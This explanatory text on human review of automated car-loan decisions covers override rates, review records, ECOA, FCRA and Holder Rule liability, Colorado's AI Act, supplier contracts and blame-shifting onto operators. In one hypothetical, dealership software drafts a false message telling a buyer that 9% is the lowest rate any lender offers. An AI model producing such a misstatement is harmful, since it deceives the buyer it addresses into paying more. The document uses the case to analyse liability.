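Companies often report how many recommendations their reviewers override because the figure is easy to collect, but it is hard to interpret. If reviewers override 1% of recommendations, they may be approving almost everything without looking, or the model may nearly always be right. A rate of 20% may reflect diligent reviewers, a poor model, or reviewers who replace good recommendations with their own preferences.

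Two reviewers can have the same override rate and opposite effects on accuracy. Suppose a model makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of which are wrong, and each reviewer overrides 50, or 5%. One overrides exactly the 50 wrong recommendations and leaves no errors. The other overrides 50 at random. On average, only two or three of these were wrong and the other 47 or 48 were correct, so the reviewer raises the number of errors from 50 to about 95.

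The company should therefore count overrides in each direction separately. An analyst who approves 40 applications the AI recommended refusing, and refuses none it recommended approving, may be finding good borrowers or may be under pressure from dealers to approve more loans. Breaking the figures down by dealer can help show which. If most of the 40 came from one dealership whose manager calls often, someone should read those files again.

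Later results are better evidence, although they take time. Suppose analysts approve 300 applicants whose estimated risk of default was 14%. If the analysts chose no better than chance, about 42 of the loans would default. If only 27 do, the analysts were probably finding people whose risk the model had overstated. If 42 do, the analysts added nothing to the prediction, though they may still have had good reasons to lend.

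Overrides that turn approvals into refusals leave no such evidence, because nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. The company can have a second analyst review a sample of these cases without seeing the first analyst's decision. It should do this even if there are few such overrides, because in each one an employee turned away someone the software would have approved.

### What the decision record must contain

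The August draft in Colorado required a firm to keep six things after a human review: the reviewer's identity, authority and training; the times of the review; the primary evidence available; the reviewer's access to information about the tool; the decision to approve, modify or override; and a written justification. Thornhill asked the department to add records, made at the time, of what the reviewer actually considered. This addition is useful because a reviewer may not open every document available. A firm should also keep the reviewer's first judgment and the model version, because without them it cannot later tell how the model's estimate affected the decision.

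In the running example, the buyer challenges the refusal on 25 March and sends a letter showing that the $250-a-month loan is paid off. This corrects the figure for other debts to $350 a month and lowers the model's estimate from 14% to 11%. If the company sends estimates between 8% and 12% to an analyst instead of approving them automatically, a second analyst reviews the case. The system withholds the new estimate until that analyst has decided, so the review happens without the model's help.

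| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision under review | Refusal of a $30,000, 72-month loan on 19 March 2027 |
| Reviewer | Senior analyst, not involved in the refusal; may approve up to $50,000; completed reviewer training in January |
| Times | Opened 30 March, 10:05; decision entered 10:27 |
| Applicant's objection | Credit report lists a loan that the buyer has paid off |
| Evidence opened | Payoff letter, two payslips, credit report, rental agreement |
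| Information about the model | Version 4.2; original estimate of 14%; cut-off of 12%; main factors were debts and loan size; debt data may be up to 60 days old |
| Facts corrected | Other debts are $350 a month, not $600 |
| Decision | Refusal confirmed |
| Reasons | With this loan at 9%, rent and debts would take $2,291 of the buyer's $3,200 monthly income, or 72%. The remaining $909 has to cover tax, food and insurance |
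| Estimate with corrected data | 11%, shown at 10:28, after the decision |
| Response to the buyer | Sent 31 March, with the corrected figures and the reasons above |

The buyer was right about the debt but did not get the loan. The review was still real, because the analyst read the new evidence, corrected the data and reached a decision that the model alone would not have recommended. The August draft counted a full reversal as a sign of meaningful review, which is reasonable as long as nobody treats a confirmed refusal as a sign that the review was not meaningful.

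The entry also gives the company a reason to check its model, which put the risk at 11% for a buyer whose rent and debts would take 72% of income. If analysts keep refusing such applicants for the same reason, the model may be giving too little weight to rent, and changing it would help more applicants than correcting its recommendations one at a time.

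## Who answers for a wrong decision

US law usually makes a company answer for a wrong refusal or a wrong rate, whether an employee or a program made the mistake. But the law does not require lenders to be right, so some mistakes leave the buyer without a claim against anyone. Inside the company, an employee may take the blame for a mistake they could not have prevented.

### A wrong refusal

In the running example, the credit report still listed a loan that the buyer had paid off. Suppose the buyer pays $900 in rent instead of $1,400 and sent the payoff letter with the application. Without the paid-off loan, rent, debts and the new loan would take 56% of income, a level at which the finance company would normally lend. An analyst who has 2.4 minutes to review the file confirms the model's refusal without opening the letter.

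Several people and firms contributed to this mistake. The earlier lender was slow to report the final payment, and the credit bureau passed on the old balance. Someone at the finance company chose the 12% cut-off, a manager set the workload, and the analyst didn't read the letter.

ECOA places its duties on the creditor, which Regulation B defines as a person who regularly takes part in credit decisions in the course of business, including by setting terms. The finance company has the same duties whether it relies on an analyst, its own model or a supplier's model, because the definition does not depend on the tools used. The Colorado General Assembly's Act also rules out the use of an automated tool as a defence to any obligation under state or federal law.

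Under Regulation B, a defective refusal notice is not a violation if the defect results from an unintentional mechanical, electronic or clerical error, the creditor had reasonable procedures to avoid such errors, and the creditor corrects the notice as soon as possible. A printing fault that drops a line from 30 letters could qualify. A lender that set its software to print the model's reasons on every letter, even when analysts had reasons of their own, would have a much weaker excuse, because the software worked as the lender intended.

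In this case the notice may be lawful. If it gives high debts as the reason, that is the true reason for the refusal, even though the debt figure was wrong. Unless the company discriminated, ECOA probably gives the buyer no remedy. A negligence claim is also unlikely to succeed, because US courts often hold that a lender owes applicants no duty of care when it decides whether to lend.

The buyer is more likely to have a claim over the data. Under the FCRA, a credit bureau must follow reasonable procedures to make its reports as accurate as possible, and must investigate disputes. The buyer can sue the earlier lender only if that lender failed to investigate properly after the bureau passed on a dispute. Neither claim covers the unread letter, but a Colorado buyer can ask the finance company for a human review. Buyers in most other states can get one only if the company agrees.

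If the refusal was discriminatory or the notice was false, the buyer can sue under ECOA for actual losses, punitive damages of up to $10,000 and legal fees. In a class action, punitive damages can't exceed $500,000 or 1% of the creditor's net worth, whichever is lower. If 10,000 applicants received the same false reason, each would get at most $50 in punitive damages.

### When the dealer is a creditor too

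A dealership that signs a retail installment contract sets the terms of credit, so it is normally a creditor. Even a dealership that only refers buyers to lenders, or chooses which lenders receive an application, counts as a creditor under Regulation B's bans on discriminating against applicants and discouraging them from applying. If a dealership's lender-matching software sent people with Hispanic surnames to more expensive lenders, the dealership could be liable even if every lender treated its applicants fairly.

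A finance company that decides whether to take the contract is also a creditor. But ECOA makes it responsible for the dealer's violation only if it knew of the act or policy, or had reasonable notice of it, before becoming involved. Quarterly figures showing a racial gap in one dealer's markups would give the company notice for that dealer's later contracts. The company gains little by not collecting these figures, since it can have reasonable notice without actual knowledge. Troutman Pepper Locke's lawyers say plaintiffs ask whether the lender had a programme for monitoring dealers and whether it acted on warning signs.

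### A wrong rate

Suppose instead that the finance company approves the loan at a buy rate of 7%. The dealership's software drafts a message falsely stating that 9% is the lowest rate any lender will offer. The finance manager sends it without checking. The buyer believes it, gives up a credit union's 8% offer and signs at 9%, which costs about $1,060 more over 72 months.

The buyer's main claim is against the dealership, for misrepresentation or under the state's consumer protection law. An employer is generally liable for what employees do in the course of their work. The finance manager could be personally liable for a deliberate lie, but the buyer has little reason to sue an employee when the dealership has more money.

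The software supplier is harder to hold liable because it has no contract with the buyer. The argument that Workday acted as an agent of employers relies on employment laws, so it may not help a borrower.

| Person or firm | What the law can reach | What it usually can't reach |
|---|---|---|
| Credit analyst | Deliberate discrimination, in some cases | An honest mistake |
| Finance manager | A deliberate lie to the buyer | A high markup that the buyer accepted, without deception or discrimination |
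| Dealer | False statements, and discrimination in choosing lenders or setting terms | A lender's own credit decision |
| Finance company | Discrimination, false or missing notices, and some claims arising from the dealer's conduct | An honest misjudgment of the buyer's risk |
| Software supplier | Duties to its customers, a share of fault in some discrimination cases, and FCRA duties if it sells consumer reports | Most buyers' claims over a wrong score or message |
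| Credit bureau | Careless procedures and failure to investigate a dispute | The lender's failure to read the buyer's evidence |

### The Holder Rule

If the dealership has closed or can't pay, the buyer may be able to claim from the finance company under the FTC's Holder Rule. Before the agency adopted the rule in 1975, a company that bought a credit contract in good faith could usually collect the whole debt even if the seller had cheated the buyer. The rule requires sellers to include a notice in consumer credit contracts that makes any later holder subject to the buyer's claims and defences against the seller. Lawyers at Troutman Pepper Locke warn that a lender that "bought a contract clean" may therefore have to defend claims over misconduct it knew nothing about.

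The buyer can't recover more from the holder than they have paid under the contract. After ten payments at 9%, the buyer in the example has paid about $5,400, which is more than enough to cover the $1,060 claim. If the dealer had instead hidden flood damage that made the car worth $15,000 less, the buyer could recover the $5,400 and use the remaining $9,600 to reduce the debt. At most, the buyer could get back every payment and cancel the $26,700 still owed, for a total of about $32,100. If a hidden defect injured the buyer and led to $80,000 in medical bills, the rest would have to come from the dealer.

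Legal fees can exceed this limit. In Pulliam v. HNL Automotive (2022), a used-car case, the California Supreme Court held that the rule does not cap the fees a buyer can recover from the holder under state law. The jury had awarded about $22,000 in damages, and the trial court had added about $170,000 in fees. Without that ruling, few lawyers would have reason to take a small claim against a finance company.

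The Holder Rule does not help a refused buyer, who has no contract. It also excludes business purchases and credit above the ceiling in federal truth-in-lending law, which was $73,400 in 2026. It does not override protections that other statutes give to companies that take over contracts. In Taylor v. Quality Hyundai (1998), a federal appeals court rejected truth-in-lending claims against such companies over dealers' hidden profits on extended warranties, because the violations were not apparent from the paperwork.

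A finance company can try to recover its loss from the dealer. Troutman Pepper Locke's lawyers describe dealer agreements that require the dealer to buy back a contract if the dealer fails to record the lender's claim on the car. A similar term could cover false statements by the dealer's chatbot, but it is worth little if the dealer has gone out of business.

### Colorado's enforcement rules

Only the state attorney general can enforce the notice, correction, review and record-keeping duties in the Colorado General Assembly's Act. A buyer who never receives a notice can complain but can't sue under the Act. Each violation counts as a deceptive trade practice, which carries a penalty of up to $20,000 under state law.

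If the attorney general thinks a firm can cure a violation, the firm gets 60 days to do so before any lawsuit. The attorney general can skip this step for knowing or repeated violations, and the cure provision expires on 1 January 2030. A cure may come too late for the buyer, since another customer could have bought the car months before the firm sends a corrected letter.

The Act does not define "repeated". If a faulty template produces 1,000 defective letters, the lender will call it one mistake, but the attorney general could count 1,000 violations. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) asked the state to limit the word to "systemic or uncorrected noncompliance". Even that definition might not help the lender, because an error in a template is arguably systemic.

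In October the attorney general's office said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw objected that this statement did not bind the office and gave no examples. The objection is fair, but the budget also suggests that enforcement will be light. For the first year, the legislature gave the department $46,190 and assumed it would need an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee. From January 2028 the attorney general must report each year how many actions the office has filed and how many cure periods it has offered.

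Colorado's three-year minimum for keeping compliance records runs from the date of the decision, so for a refusal on 19 March 2027 it ends on 19 March 2030. But an applicant generally has five years to sue under ECOA, so a lender that deletes its records after three years may have nothing to defend itself with if the applicant sues in the fourth year.

### Dividing the fault for discrimination

Applicants can still sue under Colorado's existing anti-discrimination laws. If a covered tool materially influenced the decision, the court must divide the fault between the developer and the deployer. For example, if a court awards $50,000 to job applicants and finds the software supplier 60% at fault and the dealership 40%, the supplier owes $30,000 and the dealership $20,000. If the supplier is bankrupt, the applicants may be unable to collect its share from the dealership, because the Act creates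 no joint liability beyond what existing law permits.

A developer shares the fault only if the deployer used the tool as the developer intended, documented, marketed or configured it. If a finance manager uses a general chatbot to judge credit applications when the supplier's terms forbid it, the dealership will probably bear the fault alone. A finance company that builds a model for its own use has no outside developer to share the fault with.

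The tool must also have materially influenced the decision. A lender can therefore avoid the Act's notice duties by proving that its analyst decided independently of a model it bought, but that proof also gives the supplier a defence. If the decision was discriminatory, the lender may then bear all the fault, so describing a tool as advisory can increase the lender's own responsibility.

### What a supplier contract can and can't do

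A creditor can't transfer its ECOA duties to a supplier by contract. It can only use the contract to get the information it needs and recover some of its losses. STAR, writing about software from other countries, reminds dealers that they "still hold the bag" if a tool goes wrong.

Colorado's Act requires developers to document a covered tool's intended uses, known limitations and categories of training data, and to give instructions for monitoring and human review. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft also required companies that build products on another firm's tool to pass on the original documentation in some cases. Under the draft, a developer that withholds a trade secret had to cite its legal authority and meet the disclosure duty another way.

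Colorado requires a firm's notice to include details about the tool only if the developer supplied them. ECOA makes no such exception for the reasons behind a credit refusal. A lender should therefore require the supplier to provide the main factors behind each individual score in time to meet the 30-day deadline. If the supplier won't, the lender shouldn't use the tool to refuse credit.

Contracts should also cover where the data comes from. According to Crenshaw, the October draft required firms to name their data sources and presumed that the firms knew which sources their suppliers had used. He called this infeasible for firms with many suppliers. The requirement is a burden for a small dealership, but a supplier has to be able to list its sources to help a buyer correct a mistake.

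Developers must tell customers within a "reasonable time" about material updates, which the Act defines to include changes to default settings. The notice could arrive after the update, so the contract should require advance notice and let the dealership delay the update until it has tested it.

The dealership also needs a right to audit the tool by testing it with fictional applicants and reviewing the supplier's bias tests and the logs for disputed decisions. It should be able to export those logs when the contract ends, because if the supplier deletes them with the account, the dealership could be left without the records Colorado requires. STAR suggests a clause requiring suppliers to help with regulators' inquiries.

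An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses. The Act voids any indemnity that protects a developer or deployer from damages for its own discrimination under Colorado law, and the law firm Lowenstein Sandler advises companies to check existing contracts for such terms. A supplier that has met its documentation duties can still require the dealership to cover losses from uses the supplier never intended, and either party can buy insurance.

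A supplier can still indemnify a dealership for other losses, such as those from a data breach, but a liability cap can make the indemnity almost worthless. If the dealership pays $500 a month and the contract limits the supplier's liability to one year's fees, the dealership can recover at most $6,000, however many buyers the tool harmed.

The contract should also name the party that answers applicants' requests. In August the Colorado Department of Law asked for comments on how to divide these duties when a supplier runs the tool, including when a staffing agency screens applicants for an employer. A dealership should assume that it remains responsible for each duty unless the final rules assign that duty to the supplier.

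### A named owner, the board and Britain's senior managers

Each AI tool needs a senior person responsible for it who can change its cut-off, switch it off, end the supplier's contract and hire more reviewers. A coordinator without those powers can report a problem but can't fix it. The FTC's Safeguards Rule, which covers most dealers that arrange credit, provides a model, although it concerns data security and doesn't make anyone responsible for credit decisions. It requires dealers to name a qualified person to run their information security. They may hire an outside firm for this, but they remain responsible and must assign a senior employee to oversee the firm.

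A board of directors has a more limited legal role. Directors of a Delaware corporation must make a good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious risks, and must not ignore its warnings. They owe this duty to the company and its shareholders, so a refused buyer can't sue over a breach of it. Shareholders who sue must prove bad faith, which is difficult. In a family-owned dealership, the owner usually has to do the board's job.

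Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime is the strictest of these models. It has covered banks since 2016 and most other financial firms since 2019. People in the most senior roles need a regulator's approval, and each has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can penalise the manager personally, but it must prove that the manager failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Car dealers that arrange finance as a sideline usually come under a lighter version.

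Under the regime, regulators can fine a manager who relied too heavily on a technology supplier. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of TSB Bank, £81,620. TSB had moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, and many lost access to their accounts. The regulator found that Abarca had not taken reasonable steps to make sure the bank supervised the supplier properly.

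Such penalties are rare, and the fines do not compensate customers. The regime may also encourage managers to protect themselves with paperwork instead of improving decisions. But it prevents a common evasion, in which every executive says someone else was responsible for the system.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that people often blame the nearest human operator for the failure of a system that the operator could barely control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

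One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A control-panel light went out when the system signalled a valve to close, so operators thought the valve had closed. It had stuck open, and they cut back the emergency cooling water. Early accounts stressed the operators' errors, although the panel had not shown them the valve's actual position.

The analyst with 2.4 minutes for each file is in a similar position. So is a dealership employee who is told, as STAR recommends, that staff are "the ultimate decision-makers" but has no power to approve a loan.

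An experiment supports part of the argument. Awad and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers Are Blamed More Than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*, asked people to judge hypothetical crashes in which a human and a car shared control. When both made errors, participants blamed the car less than the human. People might judge a loan refusal differently. Elish's cases are a few well-known accidents, so they can't show how often blame is misplaced.

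The law already makes the company pay most of the damages in a credit case, but the analyst can still lose a bonus or a job. Some employees do have control over the decision, and an analyst who has 15 minutes, sees the payoff letter on the screen and ignores it deserves some of the blame. Employees can also use software as an excuse, for example by telling a buyer that the system won't allow an approval when they could have overridden it.

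### Testing whether authority and blame match

A firm can use a real or planted mistake to check whether the person it would discipline could have caught and corrected it. The firm writes down who that person is, then lists what they could have known and changed at the time. They should have had the relevant evidence, enough time to read it, and the power to change the result without losing pay for doing so.

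The firm can also give the same file, screen and time limit to ten other analysts. If eight of them miss the payoff letter, the workload or the screen is probably the cause, and disciplining the original analyst won't prevent the next mistake. If only one misses it, carelessness is a more likely explanation. The psychologist James Reason recommended a similar substitution test for workplace accidents.

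| Cause of the wrong decision | Who had the power to prevent it | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst had 2.4 minutes and did not open the letter | The manager who set the workload | That manager |
| The analyst had 15 minutes and ignored the letter | The analyst | The analyst |
| The company kept a cut-off that its own tests had shown to be too strict | The head of credit | The head of credit |
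| An update changed a default setting without notice | The supplier | The supplier, and the tool's owner if the contract did not require notice |
| The finance manager sent a false message that the lenders' offers on the screen contradicted | The finance manager | The finance manager, and the dealership to the buyer |

A firm can find out whether it has a pattern by repeating this for every known mistake. Suppose a finance company finds 20 wrong refusals in a year and traces 14 to workload, bad data or the cut-off, and six to careless analysts. If the analysts' performance reviews count all 20 against them, the company has blamed them for 14 mistakes they could not have prevented. It can give analysts the power to hold a file until they have read it, or count those 14 in the reviews of the managers who set the workload, chose the data and kept the cut-off.
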